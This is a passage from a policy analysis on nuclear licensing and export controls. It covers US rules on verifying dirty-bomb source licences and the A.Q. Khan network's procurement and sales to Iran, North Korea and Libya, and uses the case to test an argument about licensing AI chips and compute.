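The NRC could have ordered sellers to start telephoning regulators while its staff were writing the rule, but its officials told GAO that there was no sufficient basis for this. The NRC and GAO disagree mostly about which harms count. When the NRC decides what security to require, it considers prompt deaths and immediate injuries from radiation, which a dirty bomb is unlikely to cause even with much more than a category 3 quantity. GAO also counts the consequences of evacuating and decontaminating a city, and estimates that a category 3 bomb could cause hundreds of deaths during the evacuation and billions of dollars in losses. If those losses count, the cost of a phone call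 before each sale seems very small by comparison.

In March 2024 the commissioners split two to two on whether to propose the rule. In 2009 a two–two vote had also defeated a plan to add category 3 sources to the tracking system. The Federal Register notice of 2 April 2024 quotes the commissioners as "unable to reach a decision" and ends the rulemaking. The notice offered no replacement for the check with the regulator. The NRC said only that it would look for another way to make two minor changes, revising the rules for confirming a licence orally and deleting an obsolete method of checking. A later GAO report, also called *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*, states that by June 2024 the NRC had stopped nearly all work on the related recommendations. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring the stronger checks by law.

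GAO accepted that the 2019 guidance on visits addressed one of its recommendations, but the guidance does nothing to stop someone who forges a licence without ever applying for one.

### Looser rules for larger sources

On 9 April 2026 the NRC proposed to relax the physical protection rules for category 1 and 2 sources, as part of the rewriting that Executive Order 14300 requires. About 80,000 such quantities of material are in use in the United States. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) lists the changes, which do not include the seller's duty to verify a licence:

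- Companies would no longer have to reinvestigate people with unescorted access every ten years. The NRC says that no reinvestigation has yet led a company to withdraw someone's access.
- Refresher security training and planning with the local police would take place at least every three years instead of every year, and also after significant changes.
- Companies would no longer have to confirm each week that their category 2 sources were still there.
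- Separate requirements for backup communications and for testing security equipment would disappear, although companies would still have to be able to detect and respond to a theft.

The weekly count is meant to catch theft by employees, who don't need a forged licence to reach the material. In April 2019 police in Arizona arrested a technician who had stolen three radiography devices from his workplace and, according to a court filing, meant to release the material at a shopping mall. The NRC argues that workers handle many category 2 sources daily and would soon notice if one were missing. That seems reasonable for a device in constant use, but less so for one that stays in storage for weeks.

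The public had until 11 May 2026 to comment on the proposal, and the order's November deadline applies to the final version.

### What licensing does against a deceptive outsider

In four of GAO's attempts, an official visited or announced a visit, and in a fifth the seller asked the regulator about the licence. Four of these five attempts failed. But American sellers accepted all five of the altered or forged licences that GAO sent them, and the NRC issued its 2007 licence without visiting the company. These numbers are small and come from tests designed to find weak points, so they do not give an overall failure rate. They do suggest that a licence does little to stop a liar unless someone inspects his premises or asks the issuing authority about him.

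This is a problem for the last step of the Khan argument, which holds that an AI licence would bind those who comply. A licensing system can also deny things to people who don't intend to comply, if they need to buy from someone who does. A government could similarly require sellers of AI chips or cloud computing to ask buyers for a licence. Licensing has no such effect when the seller doesn't need a licence and doesn't have to ask for one. Khan's Malaysian supplier was such a seller, and its customers in Dubai did not have to show it a nuclear licence, real or forged.

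## How Khan took designs from the licensed industry and bought parts for Pakistan

Step 2 of the Khan argument, that the network obtained its enrichment technology without passing through nuclear licensing, is broadly true of the parts, but the designs came from inside the lawful industry. Khan copied them while working for a contractor to Urenco, which the British, Dutch and West German governments supervised through a joint committee.

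### Khan at FDO, 1972 to 1975

Khan joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm, in May 1972. FDO did research for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, and Khan worked on strengthening the metal parts of centrifuges. Within a week he was visiting UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for the plant, but Laufer reports that he went there many times with his employers' consent.

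India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year UCN gave him documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, to translate into Dutch. He had them for 16 days without supervision. Laufer traces the P-1 and P-2 to these two designs.

*Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007) reports that a security officer responsible for Khan at Almelo told his superiors in The Hague that Khan was asking questions outside his own area of work, and that they told the officer to leave it alone. Slijper campaigns against the Dutch arms trade but draws heavily on released government documents. Frits Veerman, a colleague whom Khan had asked to photograph centrifuge papers, also raised the alarm. In October 1975, after Khan had reportedly asked suspicious questions at a nuclear trade fair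 in Switzerland, FDO moved him away from enrichment work. He left suddenly for Pakistan on 15 December, taking copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

### What the Dutch authorities did

Veerman got into trouble before Khan did. According to the Dutch Socialist Party's article *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), he spent three days under interrogation in an Amsterdam prison and later said he had refused orders to burn his letters and keep quiet. The government opened a criminal investigation only after the German television channel ZDF broadcast the story in 1979.

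A working group of officials also investigated the case that year. It could not prove beyond dispute that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained such data through him. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* describes the version parliament received in 1980 as heavily censored. The ministries did not publish the original until December 2005.

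In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons, without ruling on whether he had spied. Prosecutors did not bring the charges again because they could not serve him a summons in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, blamed the Americans for the inaction. He said that in 1975 the CIA asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow him and learn more. He said the Americans made a similar request in 1986, when Khan was using Dutch territory to buy parts. Laufer instead places the two requests in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

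Richard Barlow, who analysed Pakistan's programme for the CIA from the mid-1980s, contradicts Lubbers on 1986. He told Slijper that American officials constantly raised Khan and his Dutch suppliers with the Netherlands and were frustrated that nothing happened. Barlow cannot settle what happened in 1975, because he began working on Pakistan about a decade later. Even if Lubbers is right about both requests, they do not explain why Khan could walk around Almelo for three years without clearance.

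The Almelo clearance rule was a control on illicit diffusion, and FDO and UCN could have enforced it by turning Khan away at the gate. Urenco was stricter with Henk Slebos, a university friend of Khan's who worked for another of its contractors. Its managers complained that he kept appearing where he had no business, and after the third complaint, in 1976, his employer dismissed him. Security conditions on a lawful operator can therefore keep out people who intend to smuggle, as long as the conditions also cover the operator's contractors and somebody applies them. They are much less useful after a theft. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 December 1979 vol 976 cc278-9* (1979) records that Urenco's three governments agreed to review security in June 1979, three and a half years after Khan had left.

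### Buying the parts in Europe

Pakistan started buying before Khan left. In August 1975 S.A. Butt, a physicist at its embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company about high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Khan's list of suppliers made further purchases easier, and Slebos became one of his main agents. Slebos later claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) repeats this figure, but it may well be too high, since Slebos was a salesman boasting about his own career.

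Much of this trade was legal. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, had agreed to export goods on a "trigger list" only under IAEA safeguards, but the list covered equipment made specifically for nuclear use and left out dual-use goods. Slebos said he had sold Khan everything from electronics to construction materials, "all kinds of things that were not forbidden to deal in".

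In the largest known Dutch sale, the company VDT exported 6,200 tubes of maraging steel to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, and customs officers held another 300 at Schiphol airport. *The Khan Affair* (US Embassy in The Hague, 1980) gives a total of 6,500, which probably includes those 300. VDT's managers were convinced that the tubes were for centrifuges. Prosecutors still lost their case in 1984, because they could not prove that the tubes had been developed specifically for centrifuges. Under the law at the time, it was not enough that Pakistan might use them that way.

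Dutch officials also knew about some sales and let them go ahead. According to Slijper, the Ministry of Economic Affairs knew about the VDT deal from the start. In April 1977 Slebos's former employer, Nico Zondag, told a UCN security officer, a ministry official and an agent of the BVD, the Dutch security service, that Slebos had asked him to treat a metal tube meant for centrifuges and had shown him construction drawings. The BVD decided not to investigate Slebos further, and the tubes kept leaving the country for more than two years. FDO, Khan's old employer, also sold equipment to Pakistan. Its sales manager made three trips there and briefed the BVD before and after each one.

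The BVD may have learned something from those briefings. But a government that lets sales continue so it can watch the buyer is also helping him get what he wants, and at some point it needs to decide that it has watched long enough.

The ministry largely closed the legal route for Pakistan's purchasing agency from April 1979, after the Khan story became public. False end users seem to have become more important as a result. In 1981 the Dutch electronics company Philips sold equipment worth 800,000 guilders to Opak, a Swiss letterbox company that Slebos had set up. Opak resold it to a "chemical" company in Islamabad that was a cover for Khan's project. In another case, Dutch officials refused a licence for a lathe because they suspected that the buyer named on the papers, a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi, was buying for the nuclear programme. Slebos's lawyer later told a court that the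 company had then bought two identical lathes directly from Japan.

The penalties were light even when the authorities caught someone. In October 1983 they stopped Slebos from sending an American oscilloscope, an electronic measuring instrument, from Schiphol via Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, without the required licence. A court sentenced him to a year in prison, but in 1986 an appeals court reduced this to a six-month suspended sentence and a fine of about €9,000. The judges took into account that this was his first prosecution and that the prosecution had not proved the instrument was for the nuclear programme.

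### The British inverters of 1978

The best-documented purchase was in Britain. Emerson, an American-owned company in Swindon, had a £1.25 million contract to supply 12 large inverters, according to a news report in NonPro Archive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), a summary from the Foreign Office's file on Pakistan. The order came through Weargate Engineering. Inverters have many ordinary industrial uses, and British exporters did not need a licence for them.

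Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, warned the Department of Trade about the inverters. In July 1978 he asked in Parliament whether the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, had approved their supply, and Dell replied that he had not. Hansard's *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W* (1978) records that Emerson would have needed a licence only if the goods had been on the control list. This was correct, and it shows how little the government could do under the list.

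Allaun had also asked about an earlier purchase of inverters for Pakistan by a German company called TEAM. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, answered that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants had not been controlled at the time but now was (Hansard, 21 July 1978). Even the new rule was too narrow to stop Emerson. According to an official paper summarised by NonPro Archive, the patented features of Emerson's inverters were not specific to centrifuges.

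In August a shipment from Emerson left the port of Tilbury for Pakistan. The government told Allaun that the shipment had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A year later Allaun said in Parliament that it had turned out to be relevant, and that a third of the order had gone before the government stopped the rest. Lord Trefgarne, speaking for a new government, confirmed that Britain had supplied some inverters that Pakistan might have used for enrichment (Hansard, 9 July 1979).

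Emerson refused to give up the contract. According to NonPro Archive's summary, ministers therefore decided to put this type of inverter on the control list and then refuse the licence. The rule took effect on 9 November 1978. In 1979 the government extended it to parts and sub-assemblies so that a buyer could not get round it by ordering an inverter in pieces.

Officials did not expect this to stop Pakistan. They knew the customer already owned similar inverters from an earlier contract, had engineers trained to repair them, and had enough information to get an ordinary electronics company to make more. The Foreign Office accepted that delay might be the best it could achieve, according to another NonPro Archive summary. The order might also move to another country, which would hurt Emerson but not Khan. So in November Britain asked other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to adopt the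 same control, and the United States separately warned 12 governments.

The National Security Archive (2011) has published the answers, which were mostly polite. A West German diplomat was confident that his country's controls were "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal there. Swedish officials worried about controlling goods that were not on the trigger list. A year later, according to Rediff (2010), the American envoy Gerard Smith found "little enthusiasm" among British, French, Dutch and West German officials for a tougher line. Craig (2014) argues in *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* that Britain frequently put economic considerations ahead of non-proliferation, although in this case it did block a British factory's order.

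It is hard to say how much time the campaign gained. By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 diplomatic protests and requests about sales to Pakistan. Richard Williamson, an official at the American arms control agency, judged that the effort had been "relatively successful" against enrichment. He pointed to centrifuge parts that France and Switzerland had stopped, though 1,000 of the French parts had already gone through. His agency had helped write the protests, so he was partly assessing his own agency's work. Khan's plant at Kahuta had first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, seven months before Britain controlled exports of inverters. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

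A list of controlled goods tends to follow the purchases it is meant to stop, because officials often find out which ordinary goods matter when somebody orders them for the wrong purpose. The Dutch had the same problem in 1985, when Slebos applied to export 10,000 small steel balls, which he described as being for bicycles. They matched the size of a part in UCN's centrifuges. The ministry proposed adding such balls to its list early the next year, but they did not appear in the next revision. Governments could write a much longer list in advance, but it would cover a great deal of harmless trade. (They later tried to deal with this by asking about the end use as well as the item.)

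Once an item is listed, though, the rule can change how an honest or merely cautious supplier behaves. In 1980 Emerson heard of another possible Pakistani order for inverters. It had lost money on the Weargate contract and was willing to take the new one. NonPro Archive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) shows that this time Emerson went to the Department of Energy first.

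## What the network sold to Iran, North Korea and Libya

The suppliers who had equipped Pakistan's enrichment plant could also equip another country's, and Khan started looking for customers while Slebos was still buying for Pakistan's programme. In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official, described what it would take to produce nuclear material, and offered to sell him centrifuge technology. The official declined because he thought the project too demanding for Libya, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency's summary of Libya's nuclear history.

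The network kept buying for Pakistan long after it began selling to other countries. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer in South Africa, pleaded guilty in 2007 to making and exporting three autoclaves, a type of pressure vessel, for Pakistan's weapons programme in 1994 and 1995. In the same plea agreement, he admitted forging order forms to get vacuum equipment and working on a centrifuge plant for Libya from 1999 (National Prosecuting Authority of South Africa, 2007). Someone like Wisser could use the same skills and contacts for Libya that he had used for Pakistan.

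Exports also gave Khan a use for old machines. At least one centrifuge casing that inspectors examined in Libya had been in service until 1987 in the country that supplied it, according to the IAEA's May 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

### The members

Much of what is public about the network comes from B.S.A. Tahir, whom Malaysian police questioned after American and British intelligence officers approached them in November 2003. The police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) sets out his account. Tahir took over his family's company in Dubai when his father died in 1985, and won contracts to sell air conditioning to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. There he met Khan and the European middlemen who were supplying him. He later arranged Khan's shipments and payments. He described the network as loose, without a rigid hierarchy.

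Tahir's evidence is useful for what he admitted, but it is incomplete. He dated his own work with Khan from 1994 or 1995 and Libya's approach to 1997, although Khan had been talking to Libya since 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported that he also did not mention the workshop in South Africa.

Several of the Europeans had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Gotthard Lerch, a German living in Switzerland, had worked for the vacuum equipment maker Leybold Heraeus and looked for parts in South Africa. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss mechanical engineer, prepared safety valves and had European companies make other components, which he sent to Dubai. One of his sons, Urs, oversaw production in Malaysia, and another, Marco, owned a company that supplied machine tools. Tahir also named two suppliers in Turkey, Gunas Jireh for aluminium castings and Selim Alguadis for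 electrical equipment.

He also said that Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had set up a trading company in Dubai, had planned a workshop in Libya. Griffin and his son Paul, who later ran the company, denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment. Despite their denials, the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) imposed sanctions on both Griffins. They were among 13 people and three private companies sanctioned, including Lerch, Alguadis, Tahir and Khan.

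### Iran

Iran first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. Before the 1979 revolution it signed contracts worth about $10 billion with Western suppliers, but the contracts were never carried out, and later attempts to buy reactors from other countries also failed. Iran told inspectors that it therefore decided in the mid-1980s to buy enrichment technology on the black market. On 28 February 1987 the head of its Atomic Energy Organization asked the prime minister to approve the project, and the prime minister approved it five days later. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) takes both dates from a confidential letter that Iran handed over.

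Iran also showed the agency a one-page handwritten offer from that year. According to *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt* (2005), the offer covered a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines, and equipment for turning uranium into metal and casting it. Iran maintains that it received only drawings and some components of two disassembled centrifuges. It also received a 15-page document on making and shaping uranium metal, which would be useful for a weapon, but says it never asked for it.

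The second deal began in 1993. Iran says the network approached an Iranian company on its own initiative. Members of the network gave a different account, and the IAEA could not confirm Iran's. Components for 500 P-1 centrifuges arrived in the following years. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods in this deal. A UN Security Council embargo imposed on Libya in 1992 had left much of the country's equipment in a store in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it. The network then sold the goods to Iran.

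The Iranians complained about the quality of the P-1 parts, so the network compensated them with a full set of P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai in 1996. Key members of the network confirmed this to inspectors.

Histories often give about $3 million as the price of the 1987 sale. Tahir told the Malaysian police that a payment of roughly $3 million was for two containers of used centrifuges that he forwarded from Pakistan in 1994 or 1995. The cash, in UAE dirhams, came in two briefcases and was kept in the apartment Khan used on visits to Dubai. Iran may have paid a similar sum twice, or later writers may have attached one payment to the wrong deal.

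The IAEA calls a country's statement "consistent" if it fits everything else the agency knows, and "not inconsistent" if the agency has nothing that contradicts it but too little information to confirm it. The agency found Iran's account of what it acquired in 1987 "consistent", and Iran's claim that only three researchers worked on centrifuges until 1993 "not inconsistent".

### North Korea

There is much less evidence for the sale to North Korea, because inspectors have never examined the country's centrifuges. The State Department stated as fact that the network had supplied Iran and Libya, but wrote only that the United States "also believes" it gave North Korea centrifuge designs, equipment and technology.

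The usual figure of about two dozen centrifuges comes from the 2006 memoir of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan confessed, which says Khan sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 machines. Khan's 2004 confession covered Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Mail & Guardian (2006), but he later retracted it. In 2008 he told reporters that centrifuges had left on a North Korean plane in 2000 under the Pakistani army's supervision. Musharraf's spokesman denied this. North Korea denied for years that it was enriching uranium, then announced a programme in 2009.

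Musharraf and Khan both said that Khan's centrifuges had gone to North Korea, even though Musharraf had an interest in showing that Khan had deceived the army, and Khan in showing that the army knew. Their agreement makes the transfer more credible than either man's account of who approved it.

### Libya

Iran had engineers who could try to build centrifuges from drawings and parts, but Libya had few, so the network had to offer it a nearly complete plant.

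Libya returned to Khan five years after turning him down. Between 1989 and 1991 another senior official negotiated with him for L-1 technology (L-1 and L-2 are the IAEA's names for Libya's versions of the P-1 and P-2). Libya received drawings and some components in January 1991 but no complete centrifuge, and it felt it had overpaid. The UN embargo then interrupted the deal. When Libya first declared its programme to the IAEA in 2003, it left out these early contacts. Members of the network revealed them in 2007, and Libya then supplied the details.

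Libya and the network resumed contact in 1995. Two years later Libya received 20 assembled L-1 centrifuges and most of the components for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two complete L-2 machines as samples. It then ordered 5,000 L-2s with all the supporting equipment, and later raised the order to 10,000. Companies and workshops in 13 countries made and shipped the parts for the network. The IAEA lists these countries as Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Korea, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Across all its business, the network operated in more than 30 countries, according to an IAEA article on the South African prosecutions.

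L-2 parts began to reach Libya in large numbers in December 2002, but the network never delivered the rotating parts, so Libya could not complete any of the machines it had ordered. In late 2000 the network had sent a specialised lathe to South Africa to make rotors, but the workshop there could not get the right steel locally and returned the lathe to Dubai a year later. American investigators eventually found the lathe in Libya, where the network was equipping a workshop, Project Machine Shop 1001, to make the components that Libya could not buy abroad.

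The network also supplied uranium. Libya asked for 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride and received about 2 tonnes in 2000 and 2001. IAEA tests found that two of the three cylinders held natural uranium, which is 0.7% U-235, and the third held depleted uranium, which has even less, although the Malaysian police described the material as enriched. Two tonnes of the compound contains about 1,350 kg of uranium. If all of it were natural, the delivery would hold less than 10 kg of U-235, well below the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg, even before any losses in the plant.

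In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. Libya told inspectors that it had not checked whether the documents were credible. The IAEA was surprised, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment, but inspectors later found no sign of work on a weapon.

Libya also used a secret supplier other than Khan. In the 1980s this intermediary obtained designs for a plant to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Engineers who had worked on the designs told the IAEA that they knew the job was secret and the site would be hot and dry, but did not know who the client was. A government told the agency that nobody had received a licence to export this technology to Libya.

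Published figures for what Libya spent differ widely. The Los Angeles Times reported that, according to evidence Libya disclosed, the network's sales to the country totaled $100 million over ten years. Saif al-Islam Qaddafi, the Libyan leader's son, said in 2004 that Libya had spent $40 million, according to the Libya Herald (2012). Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency's 2008 report contains no total.

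Some of the difference may arise because some figures are for the equipment's value and others are for the price paid. A South African official valued the equipment built in South Africa for Libya at $33 million. Wisser said the workshop's owner had received 38 million rand, less than €5 million at the exchange rate the Mail & Guardian used.

### SCOPE, the factory in Malaysia

In 2001 Tahir considered making centrifuge parts in Turkey with Jireh, but took the work to SCOPE, a subsidiary of the Malaysian oil services group Scomi. SCOPE had a permanent staff of about 30 at a factory in Shah Alam. Tahir told the company the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In April 2002 Urs Tinner joined as a full-time consultant and imported and installed many of the machine tools.

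SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of the German company Bikar Metal. In October 2001 a manager in Singapore had faxed the German parent asking for an urgent delivery of aluminium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles*. The Malaysian police said the metal was not a controlled item, so buying it raised no suspicion at SCOPE.

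The factory made 14 types of component for the P-2 centrifuge, which has roughly 100 parts. It made none of the rotating parts. Tinner took back each drawing when the staff had finished with it and erased the copies on the company's computer. He told them he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his personnel file.

Laufer puts the contract at $13 million, but the police estimated it at 13 million ringgit, then worth about $3.4 million. The police had seen SCOPE's records, so the dollar figure may come from mistaking ringgit for dollars.

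Malaysia had a nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Licensing Board. After the seizure of the BBC China, the board's experts looked at photographs of the parts and could not say with confidence that they came from a centrifuge. They thought the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". The country's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts, so SCOPE had no licence to apply for, and the regulator would have had no grounds to inspect the factory even if its experts had recognised them.

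The police also argued that the NPT does not control centrifuge components. This claim is hard to reconcile with Article III.2, but Malaysia had not passed a law applying the article to private factories.

The police concluded that SCOPE's management had not known what the parts were for. The police had a delicate task because the prime minister's son was the major shareholder in the Scomi group, as VOA reported, though the prime minister promised an investigation without fear or favour. The United States later imposed sanctions on Scomi's chief executive, Shah Hakim Zain, and another Malaysian, Shamsul Bahrin bin Rukiban, without explaining in the announcement what either man had known. The shop-floor staff probably did not know what the parts were for, since Tinner would not otherwise have needed his story about trade secrets.

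### Tradefin, the workshop in South Africa

In late 1999 Wisser met Tahir and Lerch at a dinner in Dubai. Tahir offered him a commission of about $1 million to find a company that could build a system of pipes, supposedly for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates. Wisser told the police that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that", according to the Los Angeles Times. He was going through an expensive divorce and wanted the money.

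Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked on South Africa's enrichment programme in the 1980s and then owned Tradefin, an engineering company outside Johannesburg. Over three years Tradefin built a two-storey steel system to feed uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges and collect the product. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer an engineer, Daniel Geiges, to improve them. In May 2003 two men who claimed to be Egyptians spent a week testing the system. Soon afterwards Meyer was alarmed to receive a payment from Libya.

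Meyer admitted in a sworn statement that he had known the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he had not known where it would go. Wisser and Geiges at first claimed they had thought it was for purifying water, but both later admitted guilt in plea agreements.

South African law required authorisation for this work. Wisser admitted having nuclear-related material made "without authorisation", Agence France-Presse reported, and Geiges admitted breaking the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, according to Expatica (2008). Yet Meyer kept the system in an open area of his factory, where visitors could see it. The licensing requirement did not lead anyone to inspect the workshop, but it gave prosecutors an offence to charge once the police had found it.

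### Why licensing did not catch the Libyan order

Finished parts generally went to Dubai with false end-user certificates, which name a product's final user, and the network repackaged them there for Libya, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. The table follows the order from its suppliers to Libya. It includes a Japanese measuring instrument. According to Malaysiakini's *Japan's nuclear trail leads to Malaysia*, SCOPE bought the instrument in late 2001 and inspectors reportedly found it in Libya two years later.

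| Stage | Country | Licence or inspection that applied in law | Why it did not catch the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete L-1 machines and two L-2 samples | Pakistan | The government's control of its own weapons laboratory, where the IAEA made no inspections | Official protection, or Khan's abuse of his authority |
| Aluminium | Singapore, from a German-owned company | None, according to the Malaysian police | Unlisted item |
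| Machined parts | Malaysia | None under the nuclear licensing act | No rule, and staff did not know the purpose |
| Measuring instrument | Japan | Export control on listed goods | The buyer was a Malaysian toolmaker, which hid the final user |
| Gas-handling system | South Africa | Authorisation to make and export it | Nobody applied, and the network gave a false purpose |
| Electrical equipment | Turkey | Export control on listed goods | The government did not know the purpose, according to the Malaysian police |
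| Machine tools and a furnace for the Libyan workshop | Spain and Italy | Export control on listed goods | The governments did not know the purpose |
| Repackaging and forwarding | United Arab Emirates | No general export control law until 2007 | No rule, and false end users |
| Uranium hexafluoride | Origin unconfirmed; Tahir named Pakistan | Libya's duty to report it to the IAEA | Libya concealed it |

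South Africa is the one clear case in the table where a private company needed its own country's permission to make something for the network and made it without asking, so it supports the claim that smugglers ignore licences. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates support a weaker claim, because the network had no relevant licence to evade in either country. A rule could have changed what SCOPE did, though it might have made no difference to Tahir. SCOPE was an established business with a parent company to protect, and a duty to ask the regulator about unusual precision parts would have given its staff a reason to question Tinner's secrecy.

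The Japanese, Turkish, Spanish and Italian suppliers were subject to export controls. But an official reviewing a sale to a toolmaker in Malaysia has to judge it by the information about the buyer in the paperwork, and Tahir's job was to keep any mention of Libya out of those documents.

### Designs on disk

Officials could find and remove the hardware, but the drawings were harder to contain. The United States took Libya's centrifuges and parts away in early 2004, and police in South Africa found Tradefin's system packed in 11 shipping containers. Libya also handed over two compact disks, one with a full set of L-1 drawings and manuals for assembling and testing the machines, and the other with similar material for the L-2. The drawings resembled early European centrifuge designs, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), published that August. The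 material that Khan copied from Urenco's papers in the 1970s was thus now in files that anyone with a disk could duplicate.

Libya said that it had received the weapon documents only on paper. The IAEA said this was practically impossible to prove or disprove. Investigators later found that members of the network had substantial information on making a weapon, some of it on computers and some more recent than a related document found in Iran. In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, which made it easier to use and spread.

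A government that seizes a crate of parts keeps them from the buyer, but one that seizes a disk of drawings can't be sure that no copies remain. Copies can also be sent without passing through a port. But drawings alone weren't enough to build the machines. Libya had both full sets and still depended on the network for parts.

### Did Khan act alone?

Pakistan's government has maintained that Khan sold the technology without its permission. Khan said the same in his televised confession, and Musharraf pardoned him immediately. Khan later retracted the confession. Pakistan did not allow the IAEA or American investigators to interview him, so they could not question him about either account.

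The equipment suggests that other people knew. Libya's 20 complete L-1 centrifuges, most of the parts for 200 more and the two sample L-2s came from what the IAEA called the "supplier State". The IAEA did not name the country, but the evidence points to Pakistan. Tahir said Khan had told him that centrifuges went by air directly from Pakistan to Libya, and that the uranium had travelled on a Pakistani airline. Libya also gave inspectors a hard drive with a promotional film about a nuclear laboratory in the supplier state. It is difficult to believe that no official noticed people taking the machines out of a guarded weapons site, bringing them to an airport and loading them.

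However, officials could have noticed the exports without approving them. Khan had long headed the enrichment programme, so he may have been able to send equipment out on his own authority. Pakistan also gave investigators some help. In August 2004 the IAEA wrote that it needed to take its own samples where Libya's contaminated parts might have originated, and in May 2005 Pakistan sent centrifuge components for testing. The results supported Libya's claim that traces of enriched uranium had come in on foreign equipment.

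The American sanctions of 2009 named no Pakistani government body, and the State Department listed Pakistan among the countries that had worked with it to shut down the network. But the United States needed Pakistan's cooperation in Afghanistan at the time, so this is weak evidence that the Pakistani government was innocent.

The Pakistani government's role may have differed from one customer to another. Pakistan bought missile technology from North Korea in the 1990s, and critics suspect that it paid partly in centrifuges, which Pakistan denies. Such an exchange would have served a state purpose. Iran's purchase of used centrifuges with briefcases of cash looks more like private business, though an official could have shared the profits or ignored the sale. The evidence that some officials took part in or tolerated the sales is stronger than the evidence that Khan acted alone or that a single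 government policy covered all three customers.

How much licensing could have done depends on whether senior officials approved the sales. If Khan deceived his government, an independent inspector who could check the laboratory's stock and search outgoing cargo might have caught him. If senior officials approved a sale, that inspector would have been working for them, and a licensing system cannot restrain an activity that its own government protects.

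Civil licensing often does not cover such a laboratory. The American rules, for example, exempt government weapons work. Licensing could not have stopped the buyers either, because the programmes in Iran and Libya belonged to their governments. That left it to the countries where the network found its suppliers and moved its goods to refuse an export or seize a shipment, if they knew what it was for.

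## How export controls work and how the Khan case changed them

Export control failed to stop the Khan network for most of the time it operated, although Step 3 of the Khan argument credits export control and intelligence with stopping it. Albright and Hinderstein concluded in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) that Khan had succeeded for so long by exploiting weak export controls, some of them in countries that had promised to apply strict ones. Governments have since tightened many of these rules. Malaysia, where SCOPE made its centrifuge parts, had no law that covered them and later adopted a very broad one.

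### One licence application, step by step

Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010, nearly seven years after SCOPE's last shipment. According to the trade ministry's summary, *Strategic Trade Act 2010* (MITI, 2010), an exporter needs a permit to export any item on an official list. The exporter therefore starts by checking the goods against the list, a step called classification.

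Even if the law had existed, SCOPE might have honestly classified its centrifuge parts as ordinary ones. International lists cover parts specially designed for centrifuges, but SCOPE's staff did not know they were making any, and Malaysia's nuclear experts did not recognise the parts either.

Next, the exporter has to say who will use the goods and for what. The Malaysian act requires an end-use statement with every application. SCOPE's paperwork would have made this difficult. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported a delivery note addressed to Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai, for goods that went to Desert Electrical Equipment Factory on Urs Tinner's instructions, but the factory's records showed that all four consignments went to a third company, Aryash Trading. According to the Taipei Times (2008), SCOPE named Gulf Technical Industries as its customer and maintained that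 the company had never disclosed the end use. SCOPE didn't need a licence and no official asked which of the three companies would use the parts, though the answer might have been informative.

Before deciding on the application, officials usually consult other ministries and the intelligence services, which may know things about the buyer that the exporter does not. They can approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. Malaysia's ministry can also revoke a permit if the holder breaks a condition or obtained the permit improperly.

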